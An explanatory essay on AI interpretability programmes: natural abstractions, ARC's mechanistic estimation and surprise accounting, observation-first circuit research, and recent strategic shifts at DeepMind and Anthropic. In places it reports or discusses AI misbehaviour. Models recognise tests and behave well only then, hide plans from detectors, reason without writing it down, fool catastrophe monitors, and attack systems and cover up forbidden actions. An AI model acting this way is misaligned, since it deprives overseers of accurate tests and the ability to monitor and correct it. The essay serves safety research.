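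The usual example from physics is temperature. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once you know it, distant chunks reveal almost nothing more about each other. But natural latents don't always exist. If Alice and Bob compared one flip of the 70/30 coin with another, neither flip would determine the bias, because seeing one flip would leave 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias. The two observers also have to agree on how to divide up the data.

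The theorem gives interpretability researchers a reason to expect certain information in a network that nobody has examined. Either half of a long French message usually reveals its language. So if a network predicts text well and has some hidden variable that accounts for everything the two halves have in common, that variable must contain the language, however the network is built. No catalogue of features from other networks could establish this. But researchers also need to know where in the network the information is and what form it takes, which the theorem doesn't show.

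### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposed a use for this kind of theory in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The theory would specify what to look for inside an AI, and interpretability tools would find it. The plan assumes that the AI shares many concepts with people because those concepts are natural, and that it solves problems with a general search process that can work towards different goals. Developers would then:

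1. find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, it would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that finding a bad plan inside an AI doesn't show anyone how to build an AI without one. Wentworth admits that it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a target, and that a slightly wrong target could be fatal with a superintelligence. Developers would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training. Both assumptions might fail, although he suggests an AI without a general search process might not be very dangerous.

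In the comments, one critic doubted that trained networks would contain such a search, because specialised shortcuts are so much more efficient. Another pointed to the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle work towards any goal, but it relies on heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. If the goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would be of little use and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

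Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. People also take on arbitrary tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and solve them by applying the same abilities to one subproblem after another. The first critic came to accept that an AI could work like this, but still expected it to rely mostly on specialised skills.

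Giving someone a task is different from changing what they ultimately want. Commenters on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) discussed whether a small edit to the brain of a person alone on an island for fifty years could keep them working on one problem in number theory. To solve a hard problem, the person must be able to ask which questions are worth pursuing, and sooner or later they will ask why they are working on this one. One commenter thought values are spread so widely through a mind that changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind. Another answered that people can make good plans for goals they don't have, so at least their planning ability is easy to redirect for a while. That seems true, but alignment would require the new goal to last. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that an AI's concepts for what people care about may exist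 but be very fuzzy, which would make the first step of the plan difficult too.

### What the theories have said about real networks

An obvious objection is that none of this has told anyone much about a real network. Wentworth and Lorell tried to change that in late 2023 and early 2024, when they spent three or four months on an image editor that would work by changing natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. They hoped the changes would match human concepts, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, they learned little from the failure, and they later called the project a major mistake. Wentworth had got results of about the same quality in an earlier, less ambitious experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits.

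In the 2025 update, Wentworth and Lorell divide the problem into which abstractions suit the physical world and how networks come to represent them. They call natural latents a foothold on the first part and describe the second as wide open. Even on the first part, natural latents identify which variables matter but not the laws that relate them, so they might pick out the temperature and volume of a gas but not the gas law. Wentworth says that most of what people call interpretability isn't particularly relevant to the second part. He and Lorell test their mathematics mainly on ordinary physical systems, because they think a natural abstraction should show up there too.

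Some of the update's critics think the theory is too simple. They complain that it treats a particular tree and the category "tree" as the same kind of thing, and one compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy. *An Ontology of Representations* questions the more basic hope that any sufficiently capable mind will divide up the world the same way. Wentworth and Lorell can point to studies in which different AI models converge on similar representations, but these don't show that their two conditions explain the convergence. The lack of results may also reflect how few people have tried. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

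In November 2025 Wentworth argued against trying to get around the problem by training networks that are easy to interpret from the start. He thinks every such design contains a guess about the right units, for example that the network should be shaped like a decision tree or that few of its neurons should be active at once. If the guess is wrong, researchers get another mess and little indication of what to try next.

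Interpretability researchers can reasonably reply that a guess about a network's structure can help without being nearly right. Sparse autoencoders rest on the crude guess that only a few features are active at a time, yet their features seem closer to the network's real concepts than single neurons are. Researchers who also limited the connections between features found even simpler circuits, although useful levels of sparsity can make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Wentworth may still be right that guesses like these won't lead all the way to the correct units.

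Other mathematical theories, such as belief-state geometry, make more direct predictions about trained networks. The recent work closest to Wentworth's aims is probably *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), which tries to recover a network's high-level variables without specifying them in advance, though it doesn't use natural latents. Its method has theoretical guarantees. On a small network trained to judge divisibility, one recovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers thought the network might use. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, and controls scored at most 0.14. The weaker scores are hard to interpret because the method may have missed something, or the network may have learned a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need an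 independent way of knowing which variables the network uses.

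## The Alignment Research Center's formal test of an explanation

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center judge an explanation of a network by the estimates it makes possible. In this way, they try to avoid having to know which variables the network really uses. Someone who understands a network should be able to use its weights and structure to estimate facts about its behaviour, such as how often it answers correctly. Other people can then check how close the estimate is and how much computing it took. A concept can improve the estimate without being natural or even having a name.

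### The presumption of independence

This would be easy if the parts of a network were independent. When two quantities X and Y are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose using this rule to make a default guess even when nobody has shown that X and Y are independent, and revising the guess if someone later notices a connection between them.

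For example, suppose three switches are each on half the time, independently of each other. X is 1 when switches 1 and 2 are both on, and Y is 1 when switches 2 and 3 are both on. Otherwise they are 0. Each has an average of 1/4, so the default guess for the average of XY is 1/16. But X and Y both depend on switch 2. Half the time it is off, and both are 0. When it is on, X and Y are each 1 with probability 1/2, independently, so XY averages 1/4. The corrected estimate is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This is the exact average, because XY is 1 only when all three switches are on.

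Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of *x* and of *x* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one *x* in 191. But a prime *x* is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too and therefore more likely to be prime. This and some smaller corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to one in 145. Assuming independence for *x* and *x* + 1 also gives one in 191, but they are never both prime in this range, because one of them is always even. Some connections are much harder to spot. The presumption of independence implies that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none.

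Christiano and his co-authors want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

The Alignment Research Center deliberately doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the default guess for their sum is 0. Proving that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone could deliberately make the estimate worse by choosing which true facts to present. A selection of accurate findings about a network's circuits could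 mislead in the same way.

### Why not proofs?

A proof would avoid this problem, since no later argument can overturn it. The Center funded an attempt to use proofs on real networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

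By ordinary interpretability methods, the researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number they attend to most. They used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
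|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat numbers well below the largest as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The first strategy requires no understanding, but there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The second relies on how the network's parts combine. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more complicated ones built from the same numbers. This reasoning makes the proof about four million times shorter. The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's claims about its structure are correct. Shorter proofs generally left fewer parameters unexplained.

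Better understanding also improved the guarantee for a proof of a given length. One trick in the third strategy relies on some parts of the network barely varying with some of their inputs. Without this trick, the proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9%. Among strategies that treat attention as depending only on a number's size, the guarantee was tighter for networks where this was closer to true.

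*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy, measured by the proof's guarantee, and simplicity, measured by the proof's length.

Some of the same researchers have since applied the method to networks that learn modular addition. The evidence from the original experiment is fairly limited. The networks had a single layer, the researchers describe some of the correlations as only suggestive, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

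Larger networks pose a more serious problem. A proof has to cover the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each +1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if they are unrelated the total is typically about 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of a network's matrices separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

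The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024 alongside the proofs, concludes that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. Proving that errors are unrelated is usually very hard, and even cryptography rests on assumptions nobody has proved. The Center would rather presume that errors are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the Center, wrote an explanation of this kind for the same transformers. Its estimates were much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, though the explanation could in principle be wrong.

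### Surprise accounting

Without a guarantee, the Center needed another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. It proposed surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. A lower total is better. The total is high if the explanation has many details that just happen to work out, or if it leaves the behaviour looking like a coincidence.

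The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. The total falls as someone notices more of the structure:

- **The last gate is an OR.** This costs 1 bit to state, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE is now worth only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
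- **The NOT gates in the top and bottom halves follow a pattern.** This costs another 15 bits and raises the expected share of TRUE outputs to about 78%. The total barely changes, at 107.17 bits.
- **Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other.** This costs 7 more bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Nothing surprising remains, and the total is 23 bits.

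The pattern of NOT gates was almost worthless by itself but essential to the full explanation. The same could be true of an interpretability finding, so a low score for one circuit doesn't show that the finding is useless.

Surprise accounting also provides a standard for full understanding. Training selects a network's weights from a huge number of possibilities, and researchers can express the amount of selection in bits. If an explanation's total surprise is no larger than that amount, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a long list of facts is a full explanation of a network that has only memorised them.

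The bit counts are somewhat arbitrary, however, because someone has to choose the list of alternatives. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit if AND and OR are the only options, but about 2.6 bits if there are six equally likely kinds of gate. For a real network, there is no obvious list.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center settled on a more practical standard. People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. The Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation should allow an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. This kind of estimate, called a mechanistic estimate, uses the network's structure instead of sampled outputs.

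The exact conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, concerns networks whose input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. For a given *c*, let *m*(*c*) be the network's average output over random *x*, and *v*(*c*) the variance of that output. The principle is that for every network architecture there is an estimator *G* such that, for every setting of the weights, there is an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

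1. *G* takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. The average over random *c* of (*G* − *m*(*c*))² is at most ε² times the average of *v*(*c*).
3. *G* is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, *G* gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. Suppose the output is 1 for half of all *x* and 0 for the rest, whatever the context. The variance is then 0.25, so *G*'s typical error must be at most 0.005, the same as that of an average over 10,000 random samples. The context keeps the explanation from simply containing the answer, because *G* has to estimate the average for a context that the explanation's author didn't know in advance.

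The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that *G*'s estimate may not rely on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of 0. *G* runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. *G* should instead return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the explanation gives no structural reason for the other million inputs to produce 1 as well. The Center accepts this seemingly perverse estimate because it expects that if the network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of that fact, which *G* should have been given.

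This strictness makes more sense for a model that may behave well only while developers are testing it, because any estimate based on its test results would be misleading. Rare failures also take many runs to find by sampling. In one of the Center's examples, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate the chance of catastrophe as 10⁻¹⁸ after about three million runs, whereas sampling for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

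The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. The Center hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle. Someone must also be able to find the explanation. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second algorithm builds it while the network trains, in about the same time, which would roughly double the computation needed for training.

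### Where researchers have matched sampling

The clearest successes involve random networks. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, announced one of the most important in May 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks made of layers of neurons like those in the chatbot. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of each layer from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, both in theory and in practice.

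The same month, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) described methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfies a random set of logical conditions. None of these problems involves anything learned, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation. Hilton compares the programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and training is the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

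By late 2025 the Center had made some progress on trained networks, with a partial solution for those that have one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights trained. In earlier experiments, described in Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, his team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling but did worse than the best methods that didn't use them. An explanation that beats simple sampling may therefore still be less useful than a cleverer choice of test inputs.

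The Center is still improving its results on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited the public to beat the Center's methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. Prizes for later rounds total at least $100,000.

The Center also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after *n* runs is proportional to 1/*n*, so the running total of these errors, proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports several problems where this is possible. It also reports a counterexample to the general claim, found and proved by an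 internal OpenAI model. The counterexample does not affect the original principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to match sampling.

### From an estimate to a safe model

In June 2026 Michael Winer, another researcher at the Center, set out how all this might eventually make an AI safe. In the plan that Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes, developers would:

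1. watch the network during training and record new structure as it appears;
2. turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator;
3. use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe;
4. train the model to reduce that estimate.

The last step is close to what Yudkowsky warned against, since training against a detector can teach a model to hide its plans. Winer answers that the estimator should learn everything the model learns. If a plan depends on a chemical fact that the model has discovered, the advice will also contain that fact, and the estimate will reflect it.

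The Center wants to watch training instead of examining the finished network because the finished weights could be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them wouldn't help. Ordinary training probably doesn't scramble weights so thoroughly, but a method that has to work against a deceptive model can't rely on that. Most interpretability research starts from finished weights, so this objection would apply to it even if its descriptions were as precise as the Center wants.

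Winer acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, which is among the oldest parts of its agenda. He says continued failure would be a serious warning sign. His best guess is that advice should be a compressed description of the network, perhaps a series of programs that could have produced it.

The estimator also needs to handle real inputs. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so the Center would have to measure that. Winer thinks this is acceptable because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way unless someone has poisoned it. The Center has spent little time on the details, and recently even less on what the model should be aiming for, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the plan.

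The vaguest part is anomaly detection, noticing when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. Winer lists it as optional, but the Center's 2025 plan relies on it to handle a model clever enough to fool the system that flags catastrophes. Without it, the estimator might correctly predict that this system will almost never raise an alarm, while the model causes harm that the system doesn't recognise. Winer writes that nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work.

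### Networks too small to be this difficult

*AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to explain even a tiny network to this standard. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The Center has most closely studied a family of networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

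The smallest network in the family has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its possible inputs divide into a few regions, each with a simple formula for the output. The researchers checked the regions one by one and calculated that the network should make about one error in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, of which 14 are for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 are for comparing the formula's two coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 are for noticing that in two other regions the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,000. Training plausibly applied about that much selection, so the Center considers the network fully understood.

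The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would no longer count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. Their method roughly matched sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

They got stuck on a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They analysed its circuits in a way that interpretability researchers would recognise. Of its 16 neurons, one approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises the maximum. Three more work with these to calculate what the maximum would be without one particular number. This is useful for the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. With the numbers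 3, 9 and 7, the maximum changes only if the 9 is left out, and it then falls to 7.

The researchers understood this idea well enough to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 neurons. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in their own version. They also had no way to track the errors in their approximations. They therefore couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. The Center would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

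### What a readable circuit contributes

The work on the 432-parameter network was quite successful by many interpretability researchers' standards, because it identified a real algorithm in part of the network and was good enough to guide the design of a better one. It remains incomplete by the Center's standard, because running the network is still a better way to find out how often it is right than using the explanation.

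An explanation that meets the Center's test could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm reads it. The Center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. A readable circuit is useful to this programme when it supplies structure that improves an estimate, as the account of attention and copying did for the proofs about the largest of four numbers. The Center also points out that circuit research already uses heuristic arguments. When researchers say that one curve detector activates another, they presume that no other neuron cancels the effect, although they haven't ruled that out.

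How much a circuit contributes depends on what someone wants to estimate. In the three-neuron chatbot, suppose that 1% of messages are in French, 1% contain DNA and 10% are yes-or-no questions, all independently. According to the simple account, in which C computes AND, C should be active on 0.1% of messages. Including the detail that A stores DNA as −1 lowers this only slightly, to 0.099%. But under the simple account, the chatbot never fails to recognise a French yes-or-no question, while under the more detailed one it fails on 1% × 1% × 10% of messages, or one in 100,000. Sampling would need about 100,000 messages to find one such failure.

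An unreadable explanation could produce the same figure, but only if someone asked for it. Someone who can read that A stores French and DNA with opposite signs has a reason to ask what happens when a message contains both. The Center's plan instead depends on describing catastrophe in general terms and letting the estimator find the ways it could happen, so the description has to cover failures nobody has thought of.

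## The case that careful observation comes before theory

The detail about how neuron A stores DNA was useful because it raised a question nobody had thought to ask. Many interpretability researchers think sciences usually begin this way. People don't know what a theory would have to explain until they look closely and find structure they didn't expect. If so, theory-first researchers are asking for the theory too early.

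### Networks as specimens

Olah and colleagues compared their work on InceptionV1 to early microscopy, which revealed cells and so gave biologists something new to study. They proposed treating a neural network like an organism and making claims about it that experiments could refute.

Olah and colleagues took Theodor Schwann as a model. In 1839 Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept the first two, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks: features are their basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They acknowledged that some of this might also turn out to be wrong.

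They gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors really detect curves. For example, when they rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation became active. Later neurons also used the detectors for sensible purposes, such as finding circles and spirals. They admitted that the detectors might still respond to some other, rare input, and that they didn't know what many of the smaller weights did. A failure like the chatbot's DNA problem could easily go unnoticed in those gaps.

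Observing first also revealed features that a theorist might never have proposed. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smooth texture on the other. These neurons puzzled the researchers until they realised that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why he prefers to start from small parts without a prior theory. Someone who begins with a plausible idea about a network can nearly always find evidence for it, because so much of its activity correlates with the idea. He gives the example of a dog-recognising network in which one layer has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Each detector is right 90% of the time about whether a picture shows a dog, and their errors are independent. A simple classifier trained on that layer can be right 97% of the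 time by going with the majority. This looks like a dog detector, but the network doesn't combine the three signals until a later layer. Someone who looks for a goal or a search process because a theory of agency predicts one could make the same mistake.

Olah hopes that researchers will move beyond single neurons, using reliable small findings to build larger abstractions that eventually explain facts about whole networks. He compares circuits to a processor's basic instructions, which programmers rarely think about but can use to check any claim about a program. Similarly, chemists can use the ideal gas law without knowing about molecules, but they need a finer-grained theory to predict that it will fail when the gas condenses.

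Induction heads are one modest example of this in language models. They are parts of a network that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. When they form during training, the model's overall error drops visibly. Olah speculates that many circuits have similar effects and that some can form only after others. If researchers knew which circuits depended on which, they might be able to explain why models improve so regularly as they get bigger. Almost anyone would call that explanation a theory, but Olah acknowledges that it is only a hope so far.

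### Building on purpose

The safety argument for careful observation is older than the circuits work. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's hope for what he calls deliberate design. Developers mostly improve AI systems by trying things and keeping what scores well. If they understood why their systems worked, they could choose designs for known reasons and foresee more of the failures. Olah compares them to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse the forces on a bridge, they will notice when nobody has done so. Under this approach, part of the field would do nothing but catalogue the circuits that appear in different networks.

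Yudkowsky and Soares could endorse almost all of this, since they also complain that developers have recipes without knowing why they work. They disagree with Olah about whether a catalogue leads to that knowledge. Olah thought in 2019 that with enough effort people could translate a network into readable code, even if the result was as long as the Linux kernel. But he also expected the concepts of AIs well beyond human level to become alien, which is close to Yudkowsky's view and would mean that the method works worst on the most dangerous systems.

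Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. This is good evidence that descriptions of mechanisms can guide deliberate design. But the engineers in this case wanted better performance, which they could measure immediately. A developer who wanted a model with particular goals would still need a way to tell whether the design had worked.

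### The dispute of 2023

In August 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objected in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that nobody had explained how interpretability research would lead to safe AI. He read Olah's essay as little more than a hope for lucky discoveries. He also doubted that a list of features would reveal much about how dangerous a system is, because a feature that responds to guns could belong to a weapon or to a system that warns people about weapons.

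Segerie complained that interpretability researchers explain things after other people have found them. Researchers measured models' performance during training and found that models suddenly become able to copy repeated text. Interpretability researchers then connected the change to induction heads. Segerie knew of no case where they had predicted such a phenomenon first. He thought conceptual work on deception was more urgent, and that nobody had yet learned anything about deception from interpretability.

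In the comments, one critic replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. The critic considered interpretability the clearest route to a more principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this alone was enough to recommend it. In the critic's view, safety by design requires knowing what happens inside the network. Segerie answered that the argument would excuse almost any research. This seems true of the historical examples, since people also spent centuries on subjects that never became useful.

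Another commenter asked why people who wanted a principled theory of deep learning didn't work on one. Mathematicians already had a candidate, the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks whose neurons barely change during training. Interpretability would then be most useful for studying what that theory didn't explain. If a theory accounted for 80% of a model's behaviour, researchers could look inside the model for the cause of the other 20%. Without a provisional theory, they wouldn't know which of their observations were surprising.

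Defenders of interpretability answered with a result about the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to make its predictions. The neural tangent kernel gives no reason to expect this, because neurons that track an Othello board would be vanishingly rare in a random network, and in the theory training doesn't create new ones. This is a better argument than the one about Galileo, because here researchers observed something that any adequate theory has to explain. It supports doing observational and theoretical work together more than waiting for either.

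### A new science that follows the mathematics

Segerie debated the question in September 2023 with Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Bushnaq thought most published interpretability research was very bad and had no practical use. But he considered this normal for a new science, since the early work that became quantum mechanics wasn't useful for much either.

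Bushnaq blamed the field's poor results on its habit of asking what each neuron means. He compared this to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking whether a particular one is "a Safari-related transistor". To understand the laptop, someone would first look for a general way to translate transistor activity into program instructions. They could then divide the browser and the operating system into parts and study each part separately. He wanted researchers to find a similar translation in the mathematics of neural networks, without assuming that the network uses human concepts.

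Bushnaq was confident that a simpler description exists because networks work on examples outside their training data. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 examples "yes" or "no", but at most 2⁵⁰ rules that someone can write in 50 bits. If one of those short rules fits all 1,000 labels, the match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, and the rule will probably fit new examples too. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit its training data but would be useless on anything else. GPT-3 does well on new text, so Bushnaq inferred that its weights contain something much simpler than a list of 175 billion numbers.

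Segerie pointed out that chess players memorise many endgames and that a network may do the same, in which case no short description would cover them. Bushnaq replied that researchers could treat stored facts as a database and study what triggers the network to retrieve them. This seems a fair answer, but a short description can exist without anyone being able to find it. A thoroughly scrambled program has one, namely the original program, and the Alignment Research Center worries that networks may pose the same problem.

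Bushnaq set a high standard for success, saying that researchers would know they had understood a language model when they could write a decent one by hand. His complaint about neurons is also close to Wentworth's, so he is an awkward ally for anyone who thinks careful cataloguing will be enough. The two differ mainly in where they expect to find the right units. Segerie became somewhat more hopeful after the sparse autoencoder results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out soon after the debate.

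### Google DeepMind and Anthropic narrow their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by them. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would now work on specific problems that matter for making AGI safe, and judge its methods by their results on those problems.

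They gave several reasons. Ambitious research, including their own, had progressed more slowly than they had hoped. Sparse autoencoders left part of a model's activity unexplained, and that part showed no sign of shrinking. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The most important behaviour now came from large models that reason at length and use tools, and most existing methods struggle with such models. These models had also begun to do things that safety researchers had only imagined, so there was more to learn from studying them directly.

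The team regretted measuring its progress by how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, because nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from predicting something useful, that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data. This prediction turned out to be mostly false, but they still found sparse autoencoders good for discovering things they hadn't thought to look for.

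Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with very little understanding of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

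The example also shows a limit of partial understanding. The direction might include something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Nanda and his co-authors raise this possibility but think it does not apply here. A fuller account of the mechanism would show whether they are right.

A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. Until recently its main goal was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of how models think at other levels of detail.

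Lindsey's argument starts with what safety researchers at Anthropic need. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was thinking, and its internal activity may be the best evidence they have.

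### Is this a concession?

The DeepMind team has conceded part of the theory-first complaint. Soares wrote in 2022 that interpretability might keep making progress and never reach an understanding deep enough to matter. Nanda and his co-authors now say that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, and Nanda told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Unlike Soares, they think developers can make AGI go well without that depth of understanding, so they take its absence as a reason to choose other goals.

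Short timelines explain only some of this. The DeepMind researchers take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years, and they value work that would be useful by then. They also say they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they distrust long projects without clear milestones. Short timelines explain Anthropic's change better. A team that needs results within 18 months would make the same choice even if it expected to understand networks fully in ten years, so the choice is weak evidence about whether the team expects full understanding.

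The change is harder to reconcile with the natural-science argument. In 2023 Olah advised against working backwards from safety goals until the field understood neural networks better. The DeepMind team now recommends choosing a goal first in many projects, and aims to check after about two weeks whether open-ended exploration is producing anything useful. This is much closer to what Segerie had asked for. The team still wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

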